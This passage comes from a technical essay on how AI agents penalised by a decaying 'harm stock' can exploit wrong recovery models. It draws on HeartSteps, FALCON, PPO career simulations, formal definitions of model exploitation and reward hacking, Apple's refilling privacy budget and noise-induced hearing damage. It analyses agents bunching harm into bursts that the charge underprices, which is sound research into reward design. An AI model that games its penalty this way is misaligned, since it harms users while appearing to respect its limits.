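These limits also restrict bursts and rests. The dosage also includes messages the app sends to people who have been sitting still. The planner assumes a 20% chance of one between decision times if there was no walking suggestion. On that assumption, a user who is always available would have an average dosage of about 16.8 at the highest sending probability and 5.6 at the lowest, so even a very long rest would leave the dosage at about a third of its peak.

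The evidence for the 0.95 comes from HeartSteps V1, a 42-day pilot with 37 people. At each decision time, the pilot sent a suggestion with probability 0.3. Ignoring times when users were unavailable, the chance of 13 decision times (about one half-life) in a row without a suggestion was only 1%. The pilot was therefore good for measuring the effect of a suggestion but had few long breaks in which to observe recovery.

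The pilot also found strong evidence that suggestions lost their effect the longer people stayed in the study. A fading burden score may not capture this. If the app sends suggestions at a constant rate, the dosage comes within 5% of its steady level after about 12 days and then stays there on average, so it cannot account for any decline that continues after that. This is an inference from the equation, and the HeartSteps team did not test it. The algorithm could still detect some of the decline because it updates its estimate of each user's response every night.

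### What HeartSteps has shown so far

Before looking at real users, the team compared the V2 algorithm in simulation with a bandit algorithm that considered only the immediate reward. The V2 algorithm produced more reward for 29 of the 37 simulated participants. The two algorithms also estimated the effect of a suggestion differently, so the burden planning may not account for all of the improvement.

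A more serious problem for this report is that the simulated users' dosage followed the same equation as the planner's, with the same value of 0.95. Such a simulation cannot reveal model exploitation, in which an optimizer prefers one policy to another under its model even though the other policy is better under the true dynamics.

In the first field data, seven of eight people walked more in the half hour after each decision time than they had in their first week, when the app sent nothing. The average increase across all eight was 125 steps, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the suggestions from other changes in people's lives. For one participant, the estimated benefit of a suggestion fell below zero, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 0.2 and 0.4, which the team thought was probably too high.

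*Did we personalize?* later used the full study of 91 users to test whether the algorithm had really learned about individuals or only appeared to. The researchers reran the algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of the users, for whom suggestions had no benefit. Of the 63 real users with enough data, 17 had forecasts that almost always favoured sending, more than in any of the simulated trials. This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm learned something about who benefits.

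The researchers ran similar tests on particular features of a user's situation. The algorithm appeared to respond to how variable a user's recent activity had been at that time of day, with 39 of 60 users showing a consistent pattern, again more than in any simulated trial. For engagement with the app, only 4 of 43 users showed one, no more than expected by chance. The tests did not cover dosage, and the reruns computed it with the same 0.95, so the results provide no evidence about whether users recovered at the rate the algorithm assumed.

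Learning that rate from users would be difficult. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, point out that systems that interact with people have limited room to experiment, because experiments can harm or burden people or lead them to stop using the system. Also, if a burst and the recovery from it take a week, a 90-day study has room for only 12 complete cycles per person.

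Asking users how they feel would help, but surveys are a burden too. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes this burden in the decision problem. At each step, the agent first decides whether to send a survey, which reveals the user's hidden state but may make future states worse, and then whether to send an intervention. The paper's analysis shows that the information can be worth the burden. Such an agent could sometimes check whether the user has recovered, while HeartSteps has to rely on its dosage equation.

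### Fatigue without rest during a session

FALCON, the fatigue-aware deferral system of Zhang and colleagues, divides cases between an AI classifier and a simulated human expert. The expert warms up and then tires as the number of cases grows. In one setting, the expert's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to about 100% and then declines towards 70%.

FALCON's agent receives the current case and the human's workload so far as input. It learns under a CMDP with upper and lower limits on how many cases it hands over. In experiments on several image datasets, FALCON was more accurate than existing methods that gave the human the same share of the work. It also transferred to simulated experts whose fatigue patterns were not used in training.

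The expert's workload drops only between sessions, so the agent has no reason to schedule a break during one. The expert is equally accurate on the twentieth case whether it comes right after the nineteenth or an hour later. The agent can, however, learn which cases to send while the expert is still fresh.

If real experts were still tired from the day before, the overnight reset would let the agent give them a heavy load every day without accounting for that fatigue. Zhang and colleagues reasonably chose the reset to keep short-term recovery from complicating their results, but it leaves the effect of imperfect recovery untested.

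### Learners that work too hard too early

*Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) compares a planner with learning agents in two simulated careers, a bricklayer's over 49 years and a basketball power forward's over 20 seasons. The most rewarding activity at any moment also does the most damage to the body, and the damage never heals. The agent cannot observe the damage directly and receives only a warning signal, which becomes informative once the damage is fairly advanced. A career ends early if the damage passes a threshold or if the worker does too little of the main activity.

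The planner works backwards from the end of the career, so it takes later consequences into account from the first year. The learners use PPO, a common policy-gradient method. It runs the current policy, identifies which actions led to more reward than expected, and makes those actions slightly more likely.

PPO did badly when it could choose activities freely. The bricklayer's career ended at an average age of about 28, in every evaluation run because the agent chose too little of the main activity. When the researchers fixed the mix of activities at the planner's choice and let the agent decide only how hard to work, every run reached the retirement age of 65.

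But eight of the ten agents still worked in a damaging way. They started at maximum effort and slowed down steadily over the career, while the planner kept effort low from the beginning. The simulation's preservation score, which starts at 1, ended at 0.52 for these eight agents and 0.79 for the planner.

Maass and Janzen trace this to the start of the worker's career. An undamaged worker gains a lot from extra effort with no penalty yet, so the earliest updates favour maximum effort. All eight agents adopted maximum initial effort within the first 1% of training. Once the preservation score drops below 0.6, it falls faster and faster, and later restraint cannot undo the loss.

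The other two agents did better. One increased its effort before reducing it, and finished at 0.64. The other found a low-effort schedule similar to the planner's after its reward collapsed midway through training. PPO can therefore reach the prudent plan in this problem, but apparently not reliably. Ten runs are too few to say how often it fails, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of front-loading agents is 44% to 97%. The basketball simulation produced the same pattern with a smaller gap of 0.15. This adds only modest support, because both careers run on the same simulation engine.

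### When a learner would discover bursts

Since damage never heals in these careers, the experiments cannot show whether PPO would learn to use rest. They do suggest that learners may miss cycles that a planner would find, especially if the benefit is long delayed. This is an inference, and whether it holds probably depends heavily on the problem.

In the satiation example, an agent could find the best cycle through small improvements. If it starts by using the option at random half the time, it earns 0.75 per step. Its average reward rises if it becomes slightly less likely to use the option right after using it, and slightly more likely to use it after a rest. Further changes in the same direction keep raising the reward until the agent alternates perfectly and earns 1 per step. A policy-gradient method could make these changes if the agent's state includes its last action.

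The threshold fine from the earlier four-step example is harder for a learner to exploit. Slightly uneven action never brings the harm stock below the threshold of 1.5, so the learner gets no signal that larger bursts would halve the fine. A planner that compared whole schedules would find these bursts. A learner might also find them if it sometimes skipped an action while exploring, because one skipped action lowers the stock from 2 to 1.

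A designer should be cautious about concluding that a charge is safe because no bursts appeared in training. The incentive to cause harm in bursts may still exist, and a stronger optimizer or a different exploration method could find it later.

None of the studies described here directly demonstrates an agent timing bursts of harm to a modelled recovery. The bandit papers have the closest mathematics, but in them it is the value of an option that recovers. HeartSteps has a modelled recovery and real users, but it limited how much sending could vary, and the two analyses did not look for bursts. FALCON has no recovery during a session, and the simulated careers have no recovery.

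None of these studies involves language-model agents either, so they leave open how such an agent would behave on a homeostatic task, in which it has to keep a quantity near a target level over a long period. The argument that optimizers can exploit a recovery model currently depends on calculations like those above and on the general tendency of optimizers to find whatever scores well. A direct demonstration would have to measure the true harm separately from the charge, make the two recover at different speeds, and show that the agent's bursts follow the charge.

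## When a burst-and-rest schedule is acceptable

Bursts can make sensible use of real recovery, so evidence that an agent times them to the charge is not enough to decide whether they are acceptable. A designer also has to know how the schedule compares with the alternatives under the true dynamics.

### Models that rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, gives a formal definition of model exploitation. A transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. If the state includes the harm stock, the recovery model is part of the transition model. Let J_T(π) be the expected total score of policy π if the transition model T is true. Two models T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

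J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

So π scores higher under one model and π′ scores higher under the other, although the scoring rule is the same.

The definition is adapted from the one for reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). In that definition, the dynamics stay the same and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer the reverse. If it earns reward only for the attic and the bedroom, the two reward functions don't rank any pair of policies in opposite orders.

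A wrong retention factor fits both definitions. If h stands for the user's irritation, the designer has a wrong transition model. If h is just the number the software keeps, the software updates it as intended, and the mistake is that the reward penalizes that number instead of the irritation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for any exploitable pair of models, some reward function produces the same reversal under the original dynamics. But a reversal caused by changing the reward can't always be reproduced by changing the dynamics. If the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, changing the dynamics has no effect on the scores, but changing the reward still can.

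### Why some reversal almost always exists

The paper's main theorem applies when the set of policies is large enough to allow small adjustments in every direction, as it is when an agent can vary the probability of each action continuously. Any two transition models are then exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

If a small change to a policy, such as interrupting slightly more often when the stock is low, raises the score under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. Such pairs can be avoided only if, for every policy, the same small changes are improvements under both models, and the paper proves that the models would then rank all policies the same way. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not prevent reversed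 pairs.

The theorem does not apply to a short list of permitted schedules, but such a list does not guarantee safety in general. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, some simplified or altered reward function causes no reversals. (The 2026 paper adds a minor condition that their proof requires.) The equivalent claim for transition models is false in general.

Many of these reversals could be too small to matter, so the paper also defines a relaxed version. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways and the difference in score is more than ε under both. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the two models place on different outcomes after any single action, and let the reward at each step be between 0 and 1. The models cannot be ε-exploitable if the agent's effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor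 γ, is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of ε = 1, this safe horizon is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 4 steps for δ = 0.1.

Unfortunately, the formula is of little use for a recovery model like the harm stock equation. If the stock is 2, a retention factor of 0.5 puts it at exactly 1 after a step of rest, and a retention factor of 0.51 puts it at exactly 1.02. The two predictions share no probability at all, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, which is little more than one step for a small tolerance. The formula takes no account of how close 1 and 1.02 are. (This assumes that the software records the stock finely enough to tell them apart.)

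The bound is also conservative in ordinary cases. In one of the paper's examples, with an effective horizon of 10 steps, it allows reversals of up to 8.79 points, but the largest actual reversal is 0.66.

### Testing the schedule the agent chose

The definition therefore doesn't settle whether a particular agent is exploiting its model. It requires only that a reversed pair exist, and that pair could be two poor schedules that no agent would choose. Skalse and colleagues did not want to assume anything about the route that training takes, so they deliberately asked when optimizing a proxy could make things worse.

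Judging a single policy requires something to compare it with. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a base policy that represents the kind of behaviour the designer had in mind. They define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but getting a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The definition also fits the harm stock well, because an annoyance score can track irritation closely while reminders are scattered through the day but stop tracking it once the agent bunches them.

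The natural base policy for a burst-and-rest schedule is the best steady schedule. Control engineers use a similar benchmark for systems that minimize a running cost. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026) compares a controller's average performance with that of the best steady state. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (2019) calls a cycle optimal if no other feasible behaviour has a lower long-run average cost, and treats steady operation as a cycle of length one.

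Let B be the burst schedule the agent chose and S the best steady schedule under the true dynamics. If the agent optimized well and S was available to it, B scored at least as high as S under the recovery model. Unless they tied, half of the definition of model exploitation is already satisfied. The designer only has to check the other half:

J_true(S) > J_true(B)

If this holds, the agent has exploited the model. If B had scored lower than S under both, the cause would be poor optimization.

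### Three possible outcomes

Suppose an assistant may send up to four reminders every four hours. Spread out at one an hour, they earn 3 points each. Sent together, they earn 18 points in total, because they get the user to finish a form. Each reminder adds one unit of irritation, which costs 1 point per hour while it lasts and fades in proportion to its size. In the long run, one reminder therefore costs 1 / (1 − ρ) points. The designer assumes that ρ = 0.5, but the true value may be higher:

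| True ρ | Half-life of irritation | Four reminders together | One reminder an hour | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 hour | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 hours | 4.7 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 hours | −2 | −8 | 0 |

The scores are in points per four hours. If ρ really is 0.5, the model is right and the burst is the best of these schedules.

If ρ is 0.7, the model is wrong and the burst earns less than half of what the designer expected, but it is still better than any steady schedule. The designer should correct the model anyway, since the same error could reverse the ranking when two schedules are closer.

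If ρ is 0.8, the burst still looks 10 points better than silence under the designer's model, but it is actually 2 points worse.

The burst beats one reminder an hour by 6 points in every row because timing does not affect a linear charge. A designer who compared the burst only with a steady schedule of the same average amount would miss the problem at ρ = 0.8. The search for the best steady schedule must therefore include schedules with fewer reminders or none.

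The burst breaks even with silence when the half-life is about 2.8 hours, so the designer does not need to know ρ exactly either, only whether the true half-life is longer or shorter than that.

A burst can pass the test and still be worse than another burst with a longer rest. The test also relies on the scoring rule being right, so if an hour of irritation should count as more than 1 point, a harmful burst can pass.

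### What makes a burst benign

In exercise, people choose bursts and rests for good reasons, and physiologists have measured the recovery. Critical power is the highest power a person can sustain without steadily drawing on a limited reserve. Working above it uses up the reserve until the person is exhausted, and dropping below it lets the reserve refill. The used part of the reserve behaves like a harm stock.

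In one experiment reviewed in *The 'Critical Power' Concept* (Jones and Vanhatalo, 2017), cyclists who worked continuously at a hard pace lasted about 384 seconds. When they alternated 60 seconds at that pace with 30 seconds of very light pedalling, they lasted 219% longer. About a third of the longer session was light pedalling, so they did roughly twice as much hard cycling.

Whether a burst-and-rest schedule beats the best steady one depends on the goal. Someone training to sprint needs hard efforts, but a marathon runner needs to cover the distance quickly. Jones and Vanhatalo estimated from personal bests that 12 elite marathon runners averaged 96% of their critical speed, just below the pace that would start to drain the reserve.

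A burst is harmless only if the rest restores what the burst used up. In a simple model of interval exercise, a person whose average power stays below critical power could continue indefinitely. If the average is above critical power, longer rests only postpone exhaustion. Chidnok, DiMenna and colleagues (2013), in *Muscle metabolic responses during high-intensity intermittent exercise measured by 31P-MRS*, tested nine men with different rests between bouts of leg exercise. The men lasted about 304 seconds with 18-second rests, 516 with 30-second rests and 847 with 48-second rests.

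Recovery can start fast and then slow down, which makes it easy to overestimate how much a rest restores. In another experiment reviewed by Jones and Vanhatalo, people had a reserve of about 22 kilojoules when fresh. After exhausting exercise, the reserve recovered to 8 kilojoules after 2 minutes, 14 after 6 minutes and 19 after 15 minutes. A designer who fitted a constant ρ to the first two minutes would predict that only 0.7 kilojoules were still missing after 15 minutes, but 3 were. *Bi-exponential modelling of W′ reconstitution kinetics in trained cyclists* found that a model with a fast part and a slow part, each making up about half of the recovery, fit better.

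The harm itself also has to recover, not just a measurement of it. In the same experiment, oxygen uptake, which is easy to monitor, recovered with a half-time of about 74 seconds, compared with 234 seconds for the reserve. If both followed a simple exponential curve, oxygen uptake would be almost 90% recovered by the time the reserve was half full. A coach who used breathing as the signal to start again would start too early. *Maintenance of approach velocity despite increasing internal load*, a study of pole vaulters, found a similar mismatch. Eleven minutes after the last attempt, the athletes' blood lactate and self-rated effort were close to resting levels, but their heart rates were still raised.

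Peaks must not cause damage that the stock leaves out. Exercise seems to meet this condition in one respect. People did a similar amount of work above critical power, between 15.3 and 16.6 kilojoules on average, whether they went all out for three minutes, held a constant power, built up gradually or chose their own pace. Working harder used the reserve faster but apparently did not waste it. However, these figures measure performance, and a muscle torn in a single sprint would have to be counted separately. Any extra damage from a burst of reminders would also have to be counted. At ρ = 0.5, the burst is 6 points better than one reminder an hour, so if each burst did more than 6 points of extra damage, for example because some users switched off notifications, one reminder an hour would be better.

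Finally, recovery has to hold up when the cycle repeats. In *Physiological and anthropometric determinants of critical power*, 20 cyclists regained 61.9% of their reserve in the first recovery period and 58.0% in the second. The drop was statistically significant but small, and it varied widely between individuals. Jones and Vanhatalo report that phosphocreatine, a fuel muscles use for intense effort, also recovered more slowly at the end of an interval session than at the beginning. A designer who measured recovery after only one burst would miss this kind of decline.

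### What rest cannot restore

A user who was furious at nine o'clock and calm by noon still went through the anger. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer made the point that present well-being does not undo past suffering. Simmons, in *A Thousand Pleasures are Not Worth a Single Pain*, reads him as claiming that a good at one time cannot compensate for an evil at another. Schopenhauer also held that a life worth living contains no uncompensated evils, and concluded that no life is worth living. His point about past suffering is plausible even without that conclusion, and if it is right, a burst does harm even when ρ is perfectly accurate.

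How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A driver's tiredness is a risky state, harmful mainly because it makes a crash more likely. If there is no crash, sleep can restore the driver completely, but each burst of tired driving runs the risk again. With a 1% chance of a crash per burst and full recovery in between, the chance of at least one crash in 100 bursts is 63%.

Irritation is partly a risky state too, since an irritated user may abandon the assistant, but it is also unpleasant while it lasts. Rest ends the irritation but doesn't undo what the user has already felt. An assistant that reads private messages without permission wrongs the user even if the user never feels anything, and keeping quiet for three hours afterwards doesn't repair that wrong. Encarnacion's *Two Conceptions of Repair* notes that courts often describe compensation as making it as if the wrong had never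 happened, although many injuries, such as a lost limb, cannot be undone.

Wrongs don't belong in a fading harm stock, but the stock can still account for experiences properly if the designer adds up the harm over time. In the reminder example at ρ = 0.5, each burst adds 8 points in total, and those points stay in the sum after the irritation ends. A low ρ only means that the irritation ended sooner. Past harm is left out if the designer looks only at the current stock or uses a refilling budget, an allowance for harm that grows back with time.

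### Consent and compensation

One reply to the objection is that people reasonably accept temporary burdens if they agree to them and get something in return. *Pain's Evils* gives the example of a weightlifter who puts up with "the burn" only to build muscle. The pain is still bad in itself, but the weightlifter chose it, can stop at any time and gets the muscle. On Simmons's reading of Schopenhauer, the later benefit could not compensate for the pain, which would count against much ordinary training. Most people would probably see this as a reason to doubt the claim.

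The reply is weaker when someone else gets the benefit. According to the article on the *separateness of persons* at utilitarianism.net, an online textbook, a person who is harmed is compensated if they later receive a greater benefit as a result. By this standard, a HeartSteps user who puts up with several suggestions and walks more may be compensated, but a user whose notifications mainly increase visits to a company's site may not be.

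A benefit to others can still justify a burden. In *Aggregation within lives*, Temkin (2009) suggests that philosophers may have confused compensation with moral balancing, in which one consideration outweighs another. Suppose an alert wakes a doctor at night because a patient is in danger. The patient's benefit outweighs the doctor's lost sleep without compensating the doctor. A single score that subtracts irritation from reward can show that the benefit exceeds the burden, but not who received it.

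Even a net benefit to the same person may not justify harm without consent. *Wrongful life lawsuits*, a set of Pomona College course notes, presents two cases that draw on Shiffrin's *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). In one, a rescuer breaks someone's arm while pulling them out of a burning car. In the other, someone breaks a person's arm so that the person can get benefits such as time off and insurance money. People are much more inclined to hold whoever broke the arm in the second case liable, even if the injured person comes out ahead. By the same reasoning, an assistant has a better excuse for interrupting someone six times without being asked to stop a payment to a fraudster than to recommend a useful product.

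Consent can make the second kind of case acceptable, as it does for the weightlifter, but it covers only the burden the person understood. If a user agrees to four reminders at once after being told that the irritation will halve within an hour, they have not agreed to irritation that takes three hours to halve.

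## Harm that remains after the measured signal recovers

A user's irritation might halve within an hour, as the designer predicted, while each burst of reminders also leaves the user with slightly less trust in the assistant. The retention factor is then correct for the irritation, but the recovery model leaves out the lost trust, which is permanent damage because rest doesn't restore it.

### Permanent damage in the four-step example

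Take the earlier four-step example, with ρ = 0.5 and a charge capped at 2. Suppose the true harm also includes permanent damage, m, which grows whenever the harm stock is above 3 and never falls:

m(t) = m(t−1) + 0.1 · max(0, h(t) − 3)

Each unit of m costs 1 point per step from then on, but the agent's charge does not include it.

The steady assistant's stock stays at 2, so it does no permanent damage. The bursting assistant's stock reaches 4.267 at each burst, which adds 0.127 to m, and stays below 3 for the rest of the cycle. On the capped charge alone, bursts cost 1.4 per step and steady action costs 2, so bursts save 0.6 per step, or 2.4 per cycle. The totals below start from zero damage, with both stocks already in their usual patterns:

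| End of cycle | Permanent damage (cost per step) | Total saved on the capped charge | Total cost of the damage | Net saving from bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.633 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 1.013 | 19.2 | 18.2 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1.140 | 21.6 | 22.8 | −1.2 |
| 20 | 2.533 | 48.0 | 106.4 | −58.4 |

In the fifth cycle, the damage adds more cost per step than the bursts save. But the earlier savings keep the bursting assistant's total cost lower until the ninth cycle, when it becomes higher and stays there.

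The saving grows in proportion to the number of cycles, but the harm from permanent damage grows roughly with the square of that number, because the damage from each burst adds harm at every later step. Any permanent damage per burst, however small, therefore eventually outweighs the saving. If each burst did a tenth as much damage, the total harm would exceed the total saving in the 94th cycle.

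A designer who ran a trial of eight cycles would conclude that bursts were better, even with a perfect measurement of m. A short-sighted agent would make the same mistake, even if the designer penalized it for m. If the agent discounts later penalties by a factor γ per step, the damage from one burst has a total discounted penalty of 0.127 / (1 − γ). The agent still prefers bursts if γ is below about 0.937, which corresponds to an effective planning horizon of about 16 steps.

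Raising ρ would not correct the model either. If ρ is below 1, the stock still fades to nothing if the rest is long enough. If ρ is 1, nothing fades, so the steady assistant's stock grows forever even though the user's irritation stays level. The model needs separate numbers for temporary and lasting harm.

The damage comes from the size of these bursts, and smaller ones can be harmless. If an assistant does two units every second step, its stock alternates between 2.667 and 1.333. Its capped charge averages 1.67, which is 0.33 less per step than for steady action, and it never does any permanent damage. But larger bursts lower the charge further. With eight units every eighth step, the average charge falls to 0.99 while permanent damage builds up 2.4 times as fast as with four units every fourth step, so an agent that is better at minimizing this charge does more damage.

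### Apple's daily privacy allowance

In one documented case, a privacy budget refills although the lost privacy does not return. In 2016, Apple announced that it would use local differential privacy to collect some kinds of data, such as which emoji people type. The user's device adds random noise to each item before sending it. Apple can then count popular emoji across many users but can learn little about a person from any single report.

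The privacy loss, ε (epsilon), limits how much a report can reveal. For any two items x and x′ that a user might have typed, and for every possible report,

Pr(report if the item is x) ≤ e^ε · Pr(report if the item is x′)

If ε is 0, the report is equally likely whatever the user typed, so it reveals nothing. If ε is 1, the report can be at most 2.7 times as likely for one item as for another.

When a user sends several reports with independent noise, these ratios multiply, so the losses add up:

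ε_total ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

Under the composition theorem for differential privacy, the ε values of separate reports add up. Ten reports with ε = 1 can together be up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under one account of what the user typed as under another. The sum is a worst case, and reports about unrelated facts may reveal much less about any one of them. But a month of silence between two reports does not reduce the total, so the harm stock does not decay (ρ = 1).

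Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired an example in September 2017. Suppose someone has a one-in-a-million medical condition, and their phone reports on it every day with ε = 14. One report can multiply the odds that the person has the condition by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which takes them from one in a million to roughly even. A second report can multiply the odds by another 1.2 million, which makes the diagnosis almost certain.

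Apple did not at first publish its values of ε or its limits on the number of reports. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked them out from the software in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. They decompiled the code, ran it in a debugger, inspected the database that holds each device's remaining allowance, and changed each setting to see its effect. They experimented with emoji and new words, the two data types whose collection they could trigger reliably.

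The loss per item was only 1 or 2, but the software could send several items a day: two new words at a loss of 2 each, ten links into apps at 1 each, one emoji at 1 and one search item at 1, for a total of 16. The links did not seem to be active on the Mac, so the real maximum there was 6 a day. It was 14 on iPhones running iOS 10.1.1.

A background task topped up these allowances every day, regardless of how much the user had already revealed. At 16 units a day, this permitted a loss of 5,840 units a year. Wired reported that Google's system for Chrome had a stated ceiling of 8 or 9 units over a user's lifetime.

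Unused allowance also carried over. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a user types no emoji for 20 days, and the emoji allowance grows to 20. The user then types 20 emoji in one day, two in each of ten languages. The software sends ten that day and ten the next, each with a loss of 1. The quiet period allows a burst, but because losses add up, the total is no higher than if the user had sent one emoji a day. The flaw in this budget is that it never runs out, so the total loss can keep growing.

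### Apple's response and later disclosures

Apple told Wired that users had to opt in, and it disputed the figures. It said the researchers had added up privacy losses from different types of data as if they could be combined, but that Apple did not combine them or build profiles of individuals over time. It said it also discarded IP addresses and limited how long it stored the data. Korolova replied that differential privacy is supposed to protect users even if the company behaves badly, and that Apple could change its other safeguards without telling anyone.

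In early November 2017, The Loop's *Differential Privacy paper from Apple* quoted from the company's overview. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* gave more detail in December, confirming that Apple sets ε for each event, limits the number of records per day for each use, and discards any link between records when they reach the server.

Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, in a version archived in February 2022, acknowledges that many observations of one user could in theory reveal something about that user's activity. It gives a privacy loss (ε) of 4 for emoji and 2 for the types of health data people edit, with one submission a day for each. The overview says that Apple keeps the data for at most 18 months. Apple had become more open about the losses, but it still limited them by the day, and the overview gives no lifetime limit. The emoji setting alone would permit a total ε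 of 1,460 a year, compared with 365 under the settings that Tang and colleagues found.

The growing total matters in practice if someone can link a user's reports. In *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023) simulated an attacker who receives a series of noisy reports from one user and tries to work out which emoji skin tone the user chooses most often, or the political leaning of the news sites they visit. With Apple's values of ε and enough reports, the attack did much better than guessing, especially for users with strong preferences. The attack fails if Apple discards the links, as it says it does. But Gadotti and colleagues point out that users then have to trust Apple, which local differential privacy was meant to make unnecessary.

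Under a lifetime limit, the company must eventually stop collecting data from each user. IAPP's *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow* argues that keeping ε low in practice means giving up on collecting data, and that this is unrealistic. Other companies also measure privacy loss over a fixed period. For example, a Google service that reports how people travel has an ε of 2 per user per week, according to a list of deployments on the blog *Ted is writing things*.

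The Apple case shows a budget that refills even though the loss it is meant to limit does not recover. People at Apple set the limits and the software sent records on a fixed routine, so the case does not show an agent exploiting such a budget. An agent rewarded for collecting data under the same rules would have an incentive to use the full allowance every day, indefinitely.

### Hearing tests that return to normal

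Hearing loss from noise is closer to the four-step example, because the hearing threshold (the quietest sound that an ear can detect) really does recover. It rises after loud noise, then falls again over two or three weeks. *Adding Insult to Injury* (Kujawa and Liberman, 2009) describes this recovery as exponential. A harm stock with a constant ρ also recovers exponentially, so a designer could probably fit the threshold's recovery well.

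They looked for damage that the threshold does not show. They exposed 16-week-old male mice to a single two-hour session of 100-decibel noise and compared them with unexposed mice of the same age, sex and strain. They measured the auditory nerve's response to sounds of different loudness and used a microscope to count the synapses, the connections through which the ear's sensory cells pass signals to the nerve.

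A day after the noise, the mice's hearing thresholds were about 40 decibels higher at high frequencies. They were normal at two weeks and still normal months later. If less than 1 decibel of the shift remained at two weeks, the shift's half-life was under two and a half days.

No sensory cells died, but the inner hair cells, the type that sends most of the signals to the nerve, lost synapses. In the region with the largest threshold shift, the number of synapses per inner hair cell fell from about 16 to fewer than 7 within a day and had not recovered eight weeks later. The nerve's response to loud high-pitched sounds recovered to only about 40% of its original strength.

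The number of nerve cells was still close to normal at two weeks, but about half were gone after two years, compared with less than 10% in unexposed mice of the same age. Part of this damage therefore appeared long after the threshold had returned to normal, whereas the permanent damage in the four-step example happens at the moment of the burst.

The hearing threshold does not reveal the loss because it depends on a very weak response. If only half the nerve fibres remain, they can still produce that response to a sound a few decibels louder, because they fire faster and neighbouring fibres join in. *Noise-induced and age-related hearing loss* (Liberman, 2017) adds that the fibres most likely to lose their synapses respond only to louder sounds. An ear can detect a faint tone in a quiet room without them, but they are important for hearing in noisy places.

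Kujawa and Liberman point out that US noise exposure guidelines aim to prevent permanent threshold shifts, on the assumption that an exposure is harmless if thresholds recover. Their results contradict this assumption, at least in mice.

Even a large temporary shift in hearing threshold does not show whether the ear has been permanently damaged. *Aging after Noise Exposure* (Fernandez, Jeffers and colleagues, 2015) compared two noise exposures that both raised mice's thresholds temporarily. One destroyed synapses, and the other initially destroyed none. The study also found that synapse loss accelerated with age in ears that seemed to have recovered.

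There may be a level below which the damage does not occur, like the threshold of 3 in the four-step example. *Insult-induced adaptive plasticity of the auditory system* (2014) describes a mouse experiment in which noise at 100 decibels reduced the responses of the vulnerable fibres, but noise at 94 decibels did not. Six decibels is about a fourfold difference in sound energy per second, so eight hours at 94 decibels delivers about the same total energy as two hours at 100. The experiment does not show that the longer, quieter exposure would be safer, because that would require comparing the two durations.

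If a charge depended only on the threshold shift, an agent could expose the same ears to noise every few weeks, and the charge would return to near zero each time. But the damage might not grow steadily as it does in the four-step example. Kujawa and Liberman never saw more than 50–60% of the nerve cells die while the sensory cells survived, and they suggest that the rest may be less vulnerable. *Dose-Dependent Pattern of Cochlear Synaptic Degeneration in C57BL/6J Mice* (2021) does report that synapse loss from repeated exposure depends on the dose.

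### How far the mouse results apply to people

Synapse loss from noise is less certain to be permanent than it seemed in 2009. Wang, Aiken and Wang (2025), in *Consequences and Mechanisms of Noise‐Induced Cochlear Synaptopathy and Hidden Hearing Loss*, review evidence that ears repair some of the lost synapses, and argue that faulty function in the repaired ones may contribute to hearing problems. Counting synapses could therefore also overstate the recovery.

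In *Silent Damage of Noise on Cochlear Afferent Innervation in Guinea Pigs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2012) describe noise-induced synapse loss as largely irreversible in mice, but report that fewer nerve cells later die in guinea pigs than in mice.

The evidence in people is indirect. *A review of occupational noise-induced hearing loss* (2025) notes that most studies used animals, often with noise unlike typical human exposure. Examinations of human ears after death have found that synapses disappear with age, but this does not show that noise causes the loss, and doctors have no direct way to diagnose it in a living person.

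The obvious test is whether people with normal hearing thresholds and a history of noise exposure have more trouble following speech in noisy places. *Speech-in-noise discriminability after noise exposure* (2025), a study of gerbils, notes that some human studies have found such a link and others have not. Wang and colleagues say there is no solid evidence for this deficit. *Presbycusis Across the Lifespan* (2026), a review of age-related hearing loss, still describes the long-term human data as limited.

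The mouse experiments are strong evidence that a hearing test can return to normal while half the synapses in part of the ear are missing. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary noise does the same to people, or that people would notice. A threshold test cannot resolve this uncertainty about humans, which is a reason for designers to be cautious.

### A good fit to the wrong signal

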